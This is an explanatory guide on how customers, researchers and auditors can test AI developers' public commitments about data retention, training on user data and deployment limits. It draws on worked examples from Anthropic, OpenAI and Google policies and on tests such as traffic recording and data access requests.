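# How outsiders can check that AI developers' systems do what the developers say

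## What a commitment is and what can override it

A commitment is a public or contractual statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about how its systems or staff will behave. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Customers send text, images or files to those servers and receive answers, but cannot see what happens to their material on the way or afterwards. The companies therefore make commitments in contracts, privacy policies, help pages and announcements about how long they keep customers' data, whether they train on it, how they protect their models, and who may use a model for which purposes.

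An outside checker is anyone, such as a customer, researcher, auditor or regulator, who tests a commitment without controlling the developer's systems. Checking is harder because a system's behaviour depends on its defaults (what it does when nobody changes a setting) and its configuration (the settings, versions and permissions it is running with), and because the written rules have exceptions. An override is any setting, exception, later rule or legal order that makes practice differ from the headline commitment. Developers publish many of their overrides, and the law requires some of them, so a difference between the headline commitment and practice is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

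### Four kinds of commitment

Retention means keeping prompts, outputs or related records after the system has answered a request. The strictest retention promise is called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or responses once it has processed a request. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

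A training exclusion is a promise not to use certain data to train a model. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that since 1 March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its developer interface (API) unless the customer opts in.

Weight security means protecting the files that hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the filters, monitoring and account checks that the developer applies to its own service. A simple weight security commitment would be to give only a short list of approved staff access to the files.

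A deployment restriction is a stated limit on who may use a model, where, for what, or with which safeguards. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the model Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and Fable has additional safeguards. The restriction therefore controls access to the model without those safeguards.

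These promises can conflict. To enforce a limit on misuse, a developer has to look at what people do with the model. Anthropic argues on the same page that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Detecting these attacks requires keeping requests for a while, which is the reason for many of the overrides on retention.

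### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's contract into an AI tool and asks for a summary. How long the contract is stored depends first on the access route, which may be a consumer app, a business plan, an API, or another company's cloud. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, but keeps conversations in its business chat products so that users can return to them. The cloud route can add another company's rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, records a 60-day abuse-monitoring period at Google's Vertex AI service for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic gives 30 days for such models "on every platform where these models are offered". A customer who had seen only one of these figures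 would not notice the discrepancy. The two figures may describe different logs, or one page may have changed since Ansari read it.

The contract then travels encrypted across the internet, but it has to be decrypted at some point. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of a privacy-protecting AI service it announced in 2024, explains that a model needs readable text to work on. On an ordinary service, the encryption often ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers. Apple warns that the load balancer could log thousands of requests in bulk during a troubleshooting session.

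Next, the provider's servers look up the account and apply its settings. An organisation that OpenAI has approved for zero data retention (ZDR) can still switch it off for a single project, so two colleagues in one firm may be working under different retention rules. Automated classifiers also scan the material for abuse. If a page of the contract is an image and the classifier flags it as possible child abuse material, OpenAI keeps that image for manual review whatever the retention setting.

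When the model computes its answer, OpenAI may store an encrypted cache of intermediate numbers derived from the prompt on the machine that ran the model, for up to 24 hours. If the lawyer's tool calls an outside service, such as a legal database, that service's own retention policy governs whatever it receives. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt and the response, for up to 30 days after the answer is returned. ZDR removes customer content from those logs, but it does not cover every feature. The part of the API that stores whole conversations keeps them until someone deletes them, even for a customer with ZDR enabled. "Zero" therefore applies only to certain records and features, and the lawyer's firm has to know which features its tool uses.

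A new software version can change all of this overnight. It may add routine logging that accidentally captures user data, and Apple's engineers note that researchers would have no way to detect this on an ordinary cloud service. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem configuration drift. The model file stays the same while the filters, tools, memory, routing and monitoring around it change, so a conclusion that was right last month can be wrong now. The company may also run other versions for particular customers or its own staff, which a test of the public product does not cover.

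### Why practice departs from a promise

An outside checker who finds a stored prompt where there should be none knows that the system isn't doing what the developer said, but usually doesn't know why. There are four main causes, and each calls for different work.

Ambiguous wording is the easiest problem to deal with. When OpenAI tells businesses that it does not train on their data "by default", the phrase allows for exceptions made by a setting or an administrator. "Delete" can also mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer products, says that a deleted chat is removed from the user's history immediately and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days. Experiments can't settle which meaning a developer intended, but outsiders can read the definitions and exceptions and, if those don't resolve the ambiguity, ask the developer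 in writing.

An honest error occurs when the developer meant what it wrote but the system does something else. One example from Apple is an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and copies user data along with everything else. Reading more policy pages will not reveal such an error. Tests of the running service may reveal it if its effects are visible from outside, and an inspector may find it by comparing real logs with the policy. The developer is likely to cooperate because it has its own reasons to want such errors found.

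A later rule change can also override a commitment that was real when the developer made it. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable class of models. Organisations that had arranged ZDR could no longer use those models without turning retention on. In September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on two of the models until a new system was ready that would store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Someone who checked in May, July and October could have reached three different answers, all correct. Dated copies of the rules, a contract that obliges the developer to give notice, and repeated checks help outsiders track such changes.

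Deception is hard to detect because a developer that wants to mislead can also prepare the documents, the demonstration and the staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much they can rule out. They expect the lighter grades, which take from a few weeks to some months, to catch mistakes but to be less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026 they judged that the two highest grades, which aim to address deliberate deception, were not yet feasible. Ansari reaches a similar view, finding that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use already have a commercial technical basis, but are ready only where the company running the model cooperates. To guard against deception, the checker needs evidence that the developer could not have shaped: a record the developer does not control, an inspector who chooses where to look, or a legal order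 with penalties for lying.

Some gaps have causes other than deception, so not every gap needs the most demanding check. Checking promises of this sort mostly means reading footnotes. But a check suited to honest error gives little assurance against a dishonest developer, and readers can learn little from a report that a commitment "passed" unless they know which of these causes the check could have caught.

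### Five kinds of evidence

A developer's policies, contracts, technical pages and own test reports show what it has committed to and when, but they are weak evidence of what its systems do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of verification methods, rates unverified, self-reported evaluation results as giving very little confidence on their own.

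Tests from outside show how the service behaved towards the tester, through one access route, at the time of the test. The tester needs only an account, with no further permission, but cannot inspect the service's storage.

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software a machine loaded and in what configuration. It relies on trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate a running program even from the machine's operator. It can show that a particular program is running, but someone has to examine the program to find out whether it keeps data. Ansari found, in documentation dated 22 May 2026, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested answers through their APIs, though the underlying technology was commercially available.

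An auditor's inspection shows what a qualified person found in the systems and records that the developer opened to them. A regulator's demand or a court order can force the developer to disclose internal records it would rather not show, but this disclosure usually comes late and includes only what the demand or order covers.

Several of these use two tools from cryptography. One is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. According to the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so people can compare files without revealing them. A developer can publish the hash of its model weights while keeping the weights secret, and an evaluator who tested a model with that hash can later ask whether the model now serving customers has the same one. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not whether the file is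 any good. If only the developer has computed the hash, outsiders must still trust the developer to report it correctly.

A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer computes a hash of the statement and transforms it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signature does not keep the statement secret, and a false statement can still pass the check. The assurance also depends on the signing algorithm staying sound. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that in December British and American agencies confirmed a newly discovered weakness in cryptographic algorithms now in use. The agencies did not name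 the algorithms and saw no immediate and widespread threat. For now, the weakness is a reason to record which algorithm a signature uses, but it hardly justifies distrusting signatures in general.

### Why "we do not keep it" is the harder claim

A developer that claims to keep a record can prove it by producing the record. A claim not to keep the record covers every disk, backup, cache, log and subcontractor, so a single stored copy refutes it. No finite search by an outside checker can confirm the claim, because a copy could be somewhere not yet searched, and the checker cannot get into most of these places.

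Inspecting the original data doesn't reveal whether it was copied, either. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) point out in *Proving Erasure* that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary information is undetectable. Stolen model weights pose the same problem, since the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place.

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf also asked whether quantum physics could make deletion provable, because measuring a quantum state generally disturbs it. In their scheme, the user hides *n* "trap" bits at random positions among the *m* bits of a message, encoded so that reading a trap in the ordinary way scrambles it. To prove deletion, the server performs a measurement that destroys the message and announces the results, which must match the traps. Each trap the server secretly read still gives the right answer half the time, so a server that read *k*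 of them passes with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, or about one in a million when *k* is 20. But a server that reads only one bit passes with probability 1 − *n*/(2(*n* + *m*)), which is 95 per cent with 100 traps and 900 message bits, so the scheme is poor at detecting small leaks. Cryptographers have since built stronger schemes, though *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) still describes a significant inefficiency in existing ones. All of these schemes must start with quantum states, so they can't be used on a chatbot prompt, which is ordinary text.

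To check that ordinary data has been deleted, a checker can add an assumption and test for the presence of something else instead of the data's absence. If a device has a known, limited memory, the checker can fill it with random data and demand all of it back, which leaves no room for the old contents. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions proofs of this kind as a limited exception to the general impossibility of proving deletion. The assumption doesn't hold for a cloud provider, whose storage has no such known limit.

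Apple restricts what its servers can do. They have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell for administrators, and they discard their storage keys at every restart. The user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running publicly listed software. A checker can then read that software, but relies on the hardware to report correctly that the server is running it.

A third approach is to account for all computing work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that an operator could show it did not carry out a forbidden training run by producing verified receipts for all its chips' work and showing that the total adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. If the total matches, the operator had no spare computing power for the forbidden run, provided that the list of data centres is complete.

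## Turning a written promise into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a law firm's IT manager assures a client that "our AI provider doesn't keep your data". Nobody can test that claim, because it doesn't identify the product or make clear whether "keep" includes storing a copy for two years when a filter flags it. A testable claim specifies six things: the data, the access route, the model, the setting, the period and the exceptions. The checker finds these mostly by reading, which has to come before any experiment. Otherwise, the checker may spend a week testing for something the developer never promised.

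### Collecting the documents

The checker can start with the main privacy policy but usually also needs the terms of service, the data processing agreement (the contract on what a supplier may do with a business customer's personal data), the help pages, the developer documentation and any rules for particular models.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, show one way to gather a developer's written statements. They studied the consumer chatbots of six US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each company, they began with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They then opened a new account and collected the documents linked at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, but in this last step the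 researchers found a notice inside the chatbot telling users that Amazon might keep their conversations and use them to improve its AI models.

This produced 28 documents. The team coded them by hand, marking each passage according to the practice it described. Most of the categories came from California's consumer privacy law, and some came from the European Union's data protection law. The team added others for practices specific to AI, such as training on chats. A second team member reviewed each coder's work. The team did not use language models for the coding because they doubted the models' accuracy.

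Understanding OpenAI's practices alone required reading six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. In nearly every case, the secondary documents disclosed practices missing from the company's main policy.

### Who trains on conversations by default

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' chats. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI and Microsoft, which disclosed that they may train on chats and offered a way to opt out, than for Amazon. The Amazon finding depends on the notice in the chatbot, and the summary table lists the company's default as "not specified".

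Companies often write that they "may" use chats for training. King and colleagues take this to mean that they do, unless they explicitly rule it out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of what companies do, since a company can reserve a right and never use it. The finding on teenagers needs similar caution because it is also an inference. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 without explaining how they treat these users' chats, and the researchers conclude that the companies probably train on those chats.

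The paper's text and summary table also disagree in places. The text lists Google among the companies that may train on images users upload, but the table has "no" for Google. According to the text, there is no clear way to opt out at Google, but the table has "yes". Anyone who relies on a particular cell should check it against the company's document.

The researchers acknowledge that they examined a small sample at one point in time, did not code every secondary policy, and left out the technical reports that companies publish with their models. They could not determine from documents alone whether a company honours an opt-out.

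The table below gives the training defaults for three widely used products. The consumer entries for ChatGPT and Gemini date from May 2025, so a checker should confirm them in a new account.

| Product | Consumer app | Business plan | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On, with an opt-out, according to King and colleagues | Off unless the organisation opts in | Off unless the customer opts in (since 1 March 2023) |
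| Claude (Anthropic) | Unsettled; probably on, with an opt-out | Off without the customer's explicit permission | Off without the customer's express permission |
| Gemini (Google) | On; for users aged 13 to 18, off unless they opt in | Probably off, but King and colleagues give only the general pattern for business products | Outside the scope of King and colleagues; check Google's API terms |

The Claude business entry comes from Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. Anthropic makes a similar promise about any API data it retains.

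Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic trains on consumers' Claude chats by default. According to the main text of King and colleagues' paper, Anthropic trained on these chats only with the user's explicit consent until September 2025, then switched to training unless the user opts out. A footnote in the same paper describes the reverse. The footnote is almost certainly a mistake, because the main text quotes the old policy and gives separate retention periods for users who have opted out and for everyone else. But the paper describes the policy in 2025. Today's default remains unsettled until someone checks both the training clause in Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers personal use of Claude, and the initial training setting in a new account.

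### Finding which document prevails

A checker who compares several documents will usually find that two of them disagree. A signed contract normally takes precedence over a help page, and developers sometimes confirm this. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* referred customers to their contract terms or account representative for the latest list of what zero data retention (ZDR) covered. For health data, it called the signed agreement "the official source of truth".

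A narrow rule can override a general one, though. On its page about ZDR for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic explains that a separate policy determines whether ZDR customers may use its most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models". Another company's documents can also govern, depending on how a customer accesses Claude. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages in its own cloud, the cloud provider processes the data, and Anthropic refers customers to that provider's rules.

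A checker can start with the signed contract, including any clause that lets the developer change its policies by updating a web page, then read the rules for the particular model or feature, then the general documentation, and finally announcements and sales pages. If the documents still conflict, the checker should ask the developer about it in writing and record the answer with its date.

### Listing the exceptions

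Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement has several exceptions. The company may keep whatever data the law requires, and it may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which assess the text but do not include it. Work done in Anthropic's web console is not covered.

Some features also need to store data to work. According to the 4 December 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps batches of requests processed in the background for 29 days and the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer sets. Anthropic warned in an older help page that using such features "may override the zero data retention controls".

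ZDR customers can easily trigger these exceptions by accident because they often get no warning. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside ZDR. A request that uses one of these features succeeds, and its data follows the ordinary retention policy. For example, the original web search tool is eligible for ZDR, but newer versions filter results by running code, which makes them ineligible unless the customer's programmers switch the filtering off. A firm could therefore lose ZDR for its searches by updating the tool, without changing a privacy setting.

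### Saving dated copies

Developers revise these pages often, sometimes without giving a fixed date. On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic's new retention rule took effect, the help page explaining the rule gave the date of its last update only as "Updated yesterday".

That page was Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. (Mythos-class is the company's name for its most capable group of models.) By 23 October Anthropic had changed several of its assurances:

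- In June, the few staff approved to review conversations had to use tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. In October the approved reviewers were still there, but the sentence about their tools was not.
- In June, Anthropic would delete data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. In October, a flag from an automated system was enough to delay deletion.
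- In June, data from customers who used Claude through Amazon would stay "in your AWS environment". In October it would stay "in AWS", which could mean Amazon's side of the system instead of the customer's own account.

None of this proves that Anthropic's practice changed, since the company may have tidied the wording and kept the same tools. But a customer who approved the product because reviewers could not copy anything now has reason to ask whether that is still true, and needs the June copy to do so. The pages also did not all change together. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still had the exception for a safety investigation.

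A good copy includes the whole page, its address and the date of capture. A copy in an independent archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is better evidence than a screenshot because neither the checker nor the developer controls the archive. If the page requires a login, the checker can save it as a file and send the file's hash to a third party the same day, to show later that nobody has altered the file.

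Copies help only if somebody keeps making them. Nexcur's *Anthropic policy review log* commits the small firm to reviewing Anthropic's usage policy, commercial terms, privacy policy and Trust Center every quarter. Reviews on the first day of each quarter would have caught the three retention rule changes described below three to six weeks late. The list also omits the help centre and the developer documentation, where Anthropic set out most of the details. Commercial trackers such as ConductAtlas are faster, offering to send a comparison on the day a company's terms change, but a customer should first check that the tracker covers the relevant pages.

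### A worked example: Anthropic's 30-day rule

Take a bank that has ZDR and calls Claude directly through Anthropic's API. On 7 June 2026 Anthropic's headline promise was that it did not store customer data "at rest", meaning on disk, after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. With the six parts filled in, the claim is:

> When the bank's ZDR organisation sends prompts to any Claude model available to it through Anthropic's Messages API, using only eligible features, Anthropic does not store the prompts or outputs after it returns the response. It may make exceptions where the law requires or to combat misuse, and may then keep a flagged session for up to two years.

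Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring 30-day data retention for both. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). An API customer could turn retention on for one workspace (a subdivision of its account) and keep ZDR in the others, while a customer using Microsoft's cloud needed a separate subscription.

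The analyst firm behind Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described the rule as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. That is right in the sense that a ZDR agreement no longer guaranteed ZDR on the newest models. It could also suggest that Anthropic began storing the prompts of customers who had been promised otherwise, but nothing changed for a ZDR customer until it turned retention on to use a new model. The bank therefore needs a second claim alongside the first:

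> From 9 June 2026, the bank uses Fable 5 through the API only from a workspace with retention turned on. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. For other models, the earlier claim still holds.

Part of this is easy to test. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returns an error, so the bank can send a harmless prompt from a ZDR workspace to check this. An error shows that the block works, but doesn't show what Anthropic stores. If the request succeeds, someone has turned retention on, Anthropic has authorised an exception, or the block is broken.

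Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect misuse that shows only across many requests, such as espionage by states and extortion using stolen data. In September it added that criminals sometimes steal an enterprise customer's login details, and that such theft is hard to notice without monitoring for abnormal traffic.

The customers' objections were partly practical. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and amend their contracts. Some customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own staff to review anything the system flagged. This account comes from Anthropic's announcement of its remedy, so it may overrepresent the objections that the remedy answers, but there is also independent evidence of discontent. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and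 Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described pushback from enterprises that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the issue, according to a headline published alongside TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

OpenAI disputed the need for the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that on 19 August OpenAI was still running trials with early customers of a new safety system. OpenAI said the system could detect misuse across related interactions while preserving zero data retention (ZDR), by sending the company only a narrow safety signal. If this works at scale, a developer can catch attacks spread out over time without keeping its customers' prompts for a month.

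A day later Reuters reported, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic would let businesses keep the 30-day data in their own cloud. Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The ZDR it offered eligible customers on the Fable models in the meantime had conditions that a headline could easily hide. By late November, the terms in *Covered Models* limited it to a customer's own internal business applications (with separate terms for some products built on Claude) and allowed Anthropic to modify or withdraw it. The Mythos models were not part of it. If Anthropic accepted the bank, its claim for the autumn is:

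> Anthropic does not store the prompts or outputs of the bank's internal applications that use Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This applies from the date Anthropic confirms the bank's eligibility until the bank moves to EFS or Anthropic withdraws the offer, subject to the standing exceptions to ZDR.

A bank that was not eligible stayed under the June claim.

On 23 November Anthropic released EFS. Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software runs in the same cloud, scans the data every 15 minutes for signs of cyberattacks and alerts the customer if it finds any. Anthropic receives a signal about the possible threat but does not see the text of the prompts.

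Anthropic calls this arrangement "EFS ZDR" and has renamed the older one "Legacy ZDR", so "zero" now has two meanings. Under Legacy ZDR, prompts and outputs are not supposed to remain on disk anywhere at Anthropic, and nobody has to keep a copy. Under EFS, Anthropic explains, "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the data, but a copy goes to the customer's storage. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had already distinguished in August between where a mandatory copy sits and whether it exists. Where the copy sits may matter more to a bank worried about its supplier's staff, but a bank that fears a court order or a break-in at its own cloud account still has a month of prompts to protect.

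The bank's fourth claim is:

> Once the bank's EFS set-up has taken effect, and if the bank uses only eligible features, Anthropic does not store the prompts the bank sends to Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API or the outputs the bank receives. A copy stays for 30 days in the bank's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans it. Anthropic receives safety signals but not the text.

Anthropic needs to explain the exceptions to this claim in writing. In its December documentation, it reserves the right to keep flagged prompts for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the US law on health data). This appears under a heading about retention regardless of arrangement, which seems to include EFS. Yet EFS is meant to send flags to the customer, so that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Perhaps the exception covers only what Anthropic's real-time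 filters catch before the data reaches the customer's storage. The bank should ask whether the exception is limited in this way, and whether Anthropic would hold readable text under it.

It should also record its EFS configuration. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options under EFS, so outsiders cannot tell where a company's prompts are or who holds the keys just from knowing that it "has EFS". Some features stop working; for instance, the API refuses new background batches. Customers apply for access through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing it does not guarantee access.

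The November change lets the bank check its own storage to see whether copies arrive and disappear on schedule, and keep its own log of who opens them. The bank still cannot search Anthropic's systems for another copy.

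## Checking how long user data is kept and who can read it

The bank in the last example could look in its own cloud storage, but people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home can't inspect the storage that holds their data, and most business customers can see little more. Both groups can still test what their own devices send, what past data the product brings back and what the company hands over on request. To interpret those tests, they need to know what "deleted" means, because pressing a delete button starts several separate events.

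### What happens after someone presses delete

OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. Until then, the product's live database may still hold the text. Many databases hide a deleted record at first and erase it in a later clean-up job.

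Companies delete backups on a separate schedule from live data. They copy their databases regularly to recover from failures, and last night's copy still contains a chat that the user deletes this morning. Engineers seldom edit an old backup to remove one person's record, and usually wait for the whole copy to expire. A promise to delete data within 30 days is therefore unclear about backups unless it mentions them.

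Companies also copy some chats out of the main system for people to read. The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that deleting one's activity does not delete chats that human reviewers have seen, which Google keeps for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects the user's identity but makes the copy hard for the user to trace.

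OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026 has a similar exception. If users let OpenAI train on their content, deleting a chat does not remove copies that the company has already de-identified (stripped of details that point to a person) and separated from the account. The policy gives no time limit for keeping these copies.

### The periods that companies promise consumers

The table shows the main periods for personal accounts. Each company reserves the right to keep some data longer for legal or safety reasons.

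| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Five years if the user allows training; otherwise Anthropic gives 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 72 hours until November 2026, then about two months | 30 days by default |
| Notable exception | De-identified copies, no stated limit | Human-reviewed chats, up to three years | Feedback, five years |

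Google's stated 72-hour retention period for Gemini chats applied to temporary chats and to all chats when the user had turned off a setting called Keep Activity. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reported that Google's help pages still gave this period on 8 November. Google changed it on 16 November. *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (Dellinger, 2026) compared the new privacy page with an archived copy and found that Google would now keep chats with history turned off for around two months, about twenty times as long. The settings screen in the app still gave 72 hours on 17 November.

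Google called the change a safety measure and declined to comment further to Dellinger. At the same time, it split Keep Activity into two settings so users can save their history without allowing training on it. *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026) reports that both new settings start switched off for people who had already turned Keep Activity off. Google did not answer when asked whether the longer retention period would affect who reads or reviews the chats. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the update would reach users worldwide over the following weeks, so in early December two people with the same settings may be under different rules.

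Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, announced on 28 August 2025, extended data retention to five years for users of the Free, Pro and Max plans who allow training, including when they use Claude Code with those accounts. Everyone else on these plans stayed on the existing 30-day period. The 30 days start when a user deletes a chat, so undeleted chats do not disappear from the history after a month. The change did not apply to business plans or the API.

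The five-year period covers only new or resumed chats, so if someone who allows training adds a line to an old conversation, the longer period applies to that conversation too. The announcement gives users until 8 October 2025 to choose, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists 28 September as the policy's original effective date. Anthropic probably edited the announcement without changing its August date.

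Feedback can override all of these choices. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may also collect up to the last 24 hours of chats and any uploaded files, and keep what its teams review for up to three years. OpenAI may still train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs up or down, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A checker running any of the tests below should avoid using the feedback buttons.

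On work accounts, an administrator's settings apply as well as the user's. Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) describes how an organisation's administrators control whether staff can have temporary chats or delete conversations in Gemini.

### How a court order kept deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company over copyright and hoped to find evidence in users' chats. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI had been saving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June.

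The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. The software engineer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that these API customers were paying for a service with a 30-day retention policy.

The preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said ZDR data was unaffected because the company never stored it. The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers. A customer who worries about future lawsuits can rely more on ZDR than on a court's exclusion, because a judge who later widens an order still can't preserve text that no longer exists.

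OpenAI announced in an update dated 22 October that its duty to keep new data indefinitely had ended on 26 September 2025. It still held some users' data dating from April to September, because the newspaper continued to demand it, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI doesn't explain why the period starts in April, but the reason may be that a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been inside the 30-day window when the order arrived.

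The plaintiffs also wanted to read chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a demand for 20 million consumer conversations, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI says the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion. This demand did not cover business plans or the API. In November 2025 OpenAI was asking the court to reject it and using a procedure to remove names, passwords and other sensitive details from the affected chats. This is one side's account of a lawsuit, and it omits the newspaper's reasons for rejecting the narrower searches that OpenAI offered.

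OpenAI had always reserved the right to keep data when the law required it, so the order fell within the written exceptions to its 30-day promise. But for about three weeks, OpenAI did not tell users that the exception now covered almost every consumer chat.

### Recording what an app sends

A checker can find out what an app or coding tool sends by running a proxy, a program that passes messages between the tool and the internet. The messages are normally encrypted, so the checker first makes the computer trust a certificate the proxy created. The tool then encrypts its messages to the proxy, which decrypts and records them before encrypting them again for the developer's server. Some apps accept only the developer's own certificate and won't connect through the proxy. For these apps, an ordinary network recording still shows the servers' addresses and the amount of data, but not the text.

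To test a coding tool, the checker could make a folder with three files and put a different random string in each. The checker then gives the tool a task that requires the first file and has nothing to do with the second, and changes the tool's settings to forbid it to open the third. After the task, the checker decompresses the recorded messages and searches them for the strings. If the third string is there, the tool sent a file that its settings should have protected. The checker can then repeat the task with usage reporting turned off and see which messages stop.

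This test can disprove a claim that a file never leaves the computer, and it can reveal that the tool sends data directly to a second company. A recording that shows neither problem covers only one version of the tool doing one task. The test also can't detect whether the developer's server passes the prompt on to a subcontractor, because that message never crosses the checker's machine. The recording also doesn't show how long anyone keeps the data they receive.

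The checker should also look at what the app stores on the user's computer. In July 2024, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing conversations in plain text, so anyone who got into the computer could have read them (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). Finding this required no access to OpenAI's servers, and an inspection of those servers would have missed it.

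### Asking the company for one's own data

Most chatbots let users export their history. Users can also make a formal data access request for the personal data the company holds about them, including data the product never displays. OpenAI accepts these requests through its privacy portal or by email. European law generally gives a company one month to reply, and people elsewhere may have weaker rights or none.

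The checker should give the account, the date and the title of the deleted chat, because a company is likely to answer a vague request vaguely. The checker should also ask separately about backups, safety records, reviewers' copies and data held for legal reasons. If the company sends back a chat that it should have deleted, this is strong evidence that it kept the chat, because the copy came from the company itself. If it replies that it has nothing, the checker has only the company's word, though a false reply to a formal request carries more legal risk than an imprecise sentence on a help page.

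The longest-lasting copies may be the hardest to get. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years without a link to the user's account. OpenAI also separates de-identified chats from accounts. A company can therefore truthfully tell a user that it finds nothing under their name while the text of their conversation is still in a dataset for reviewers.

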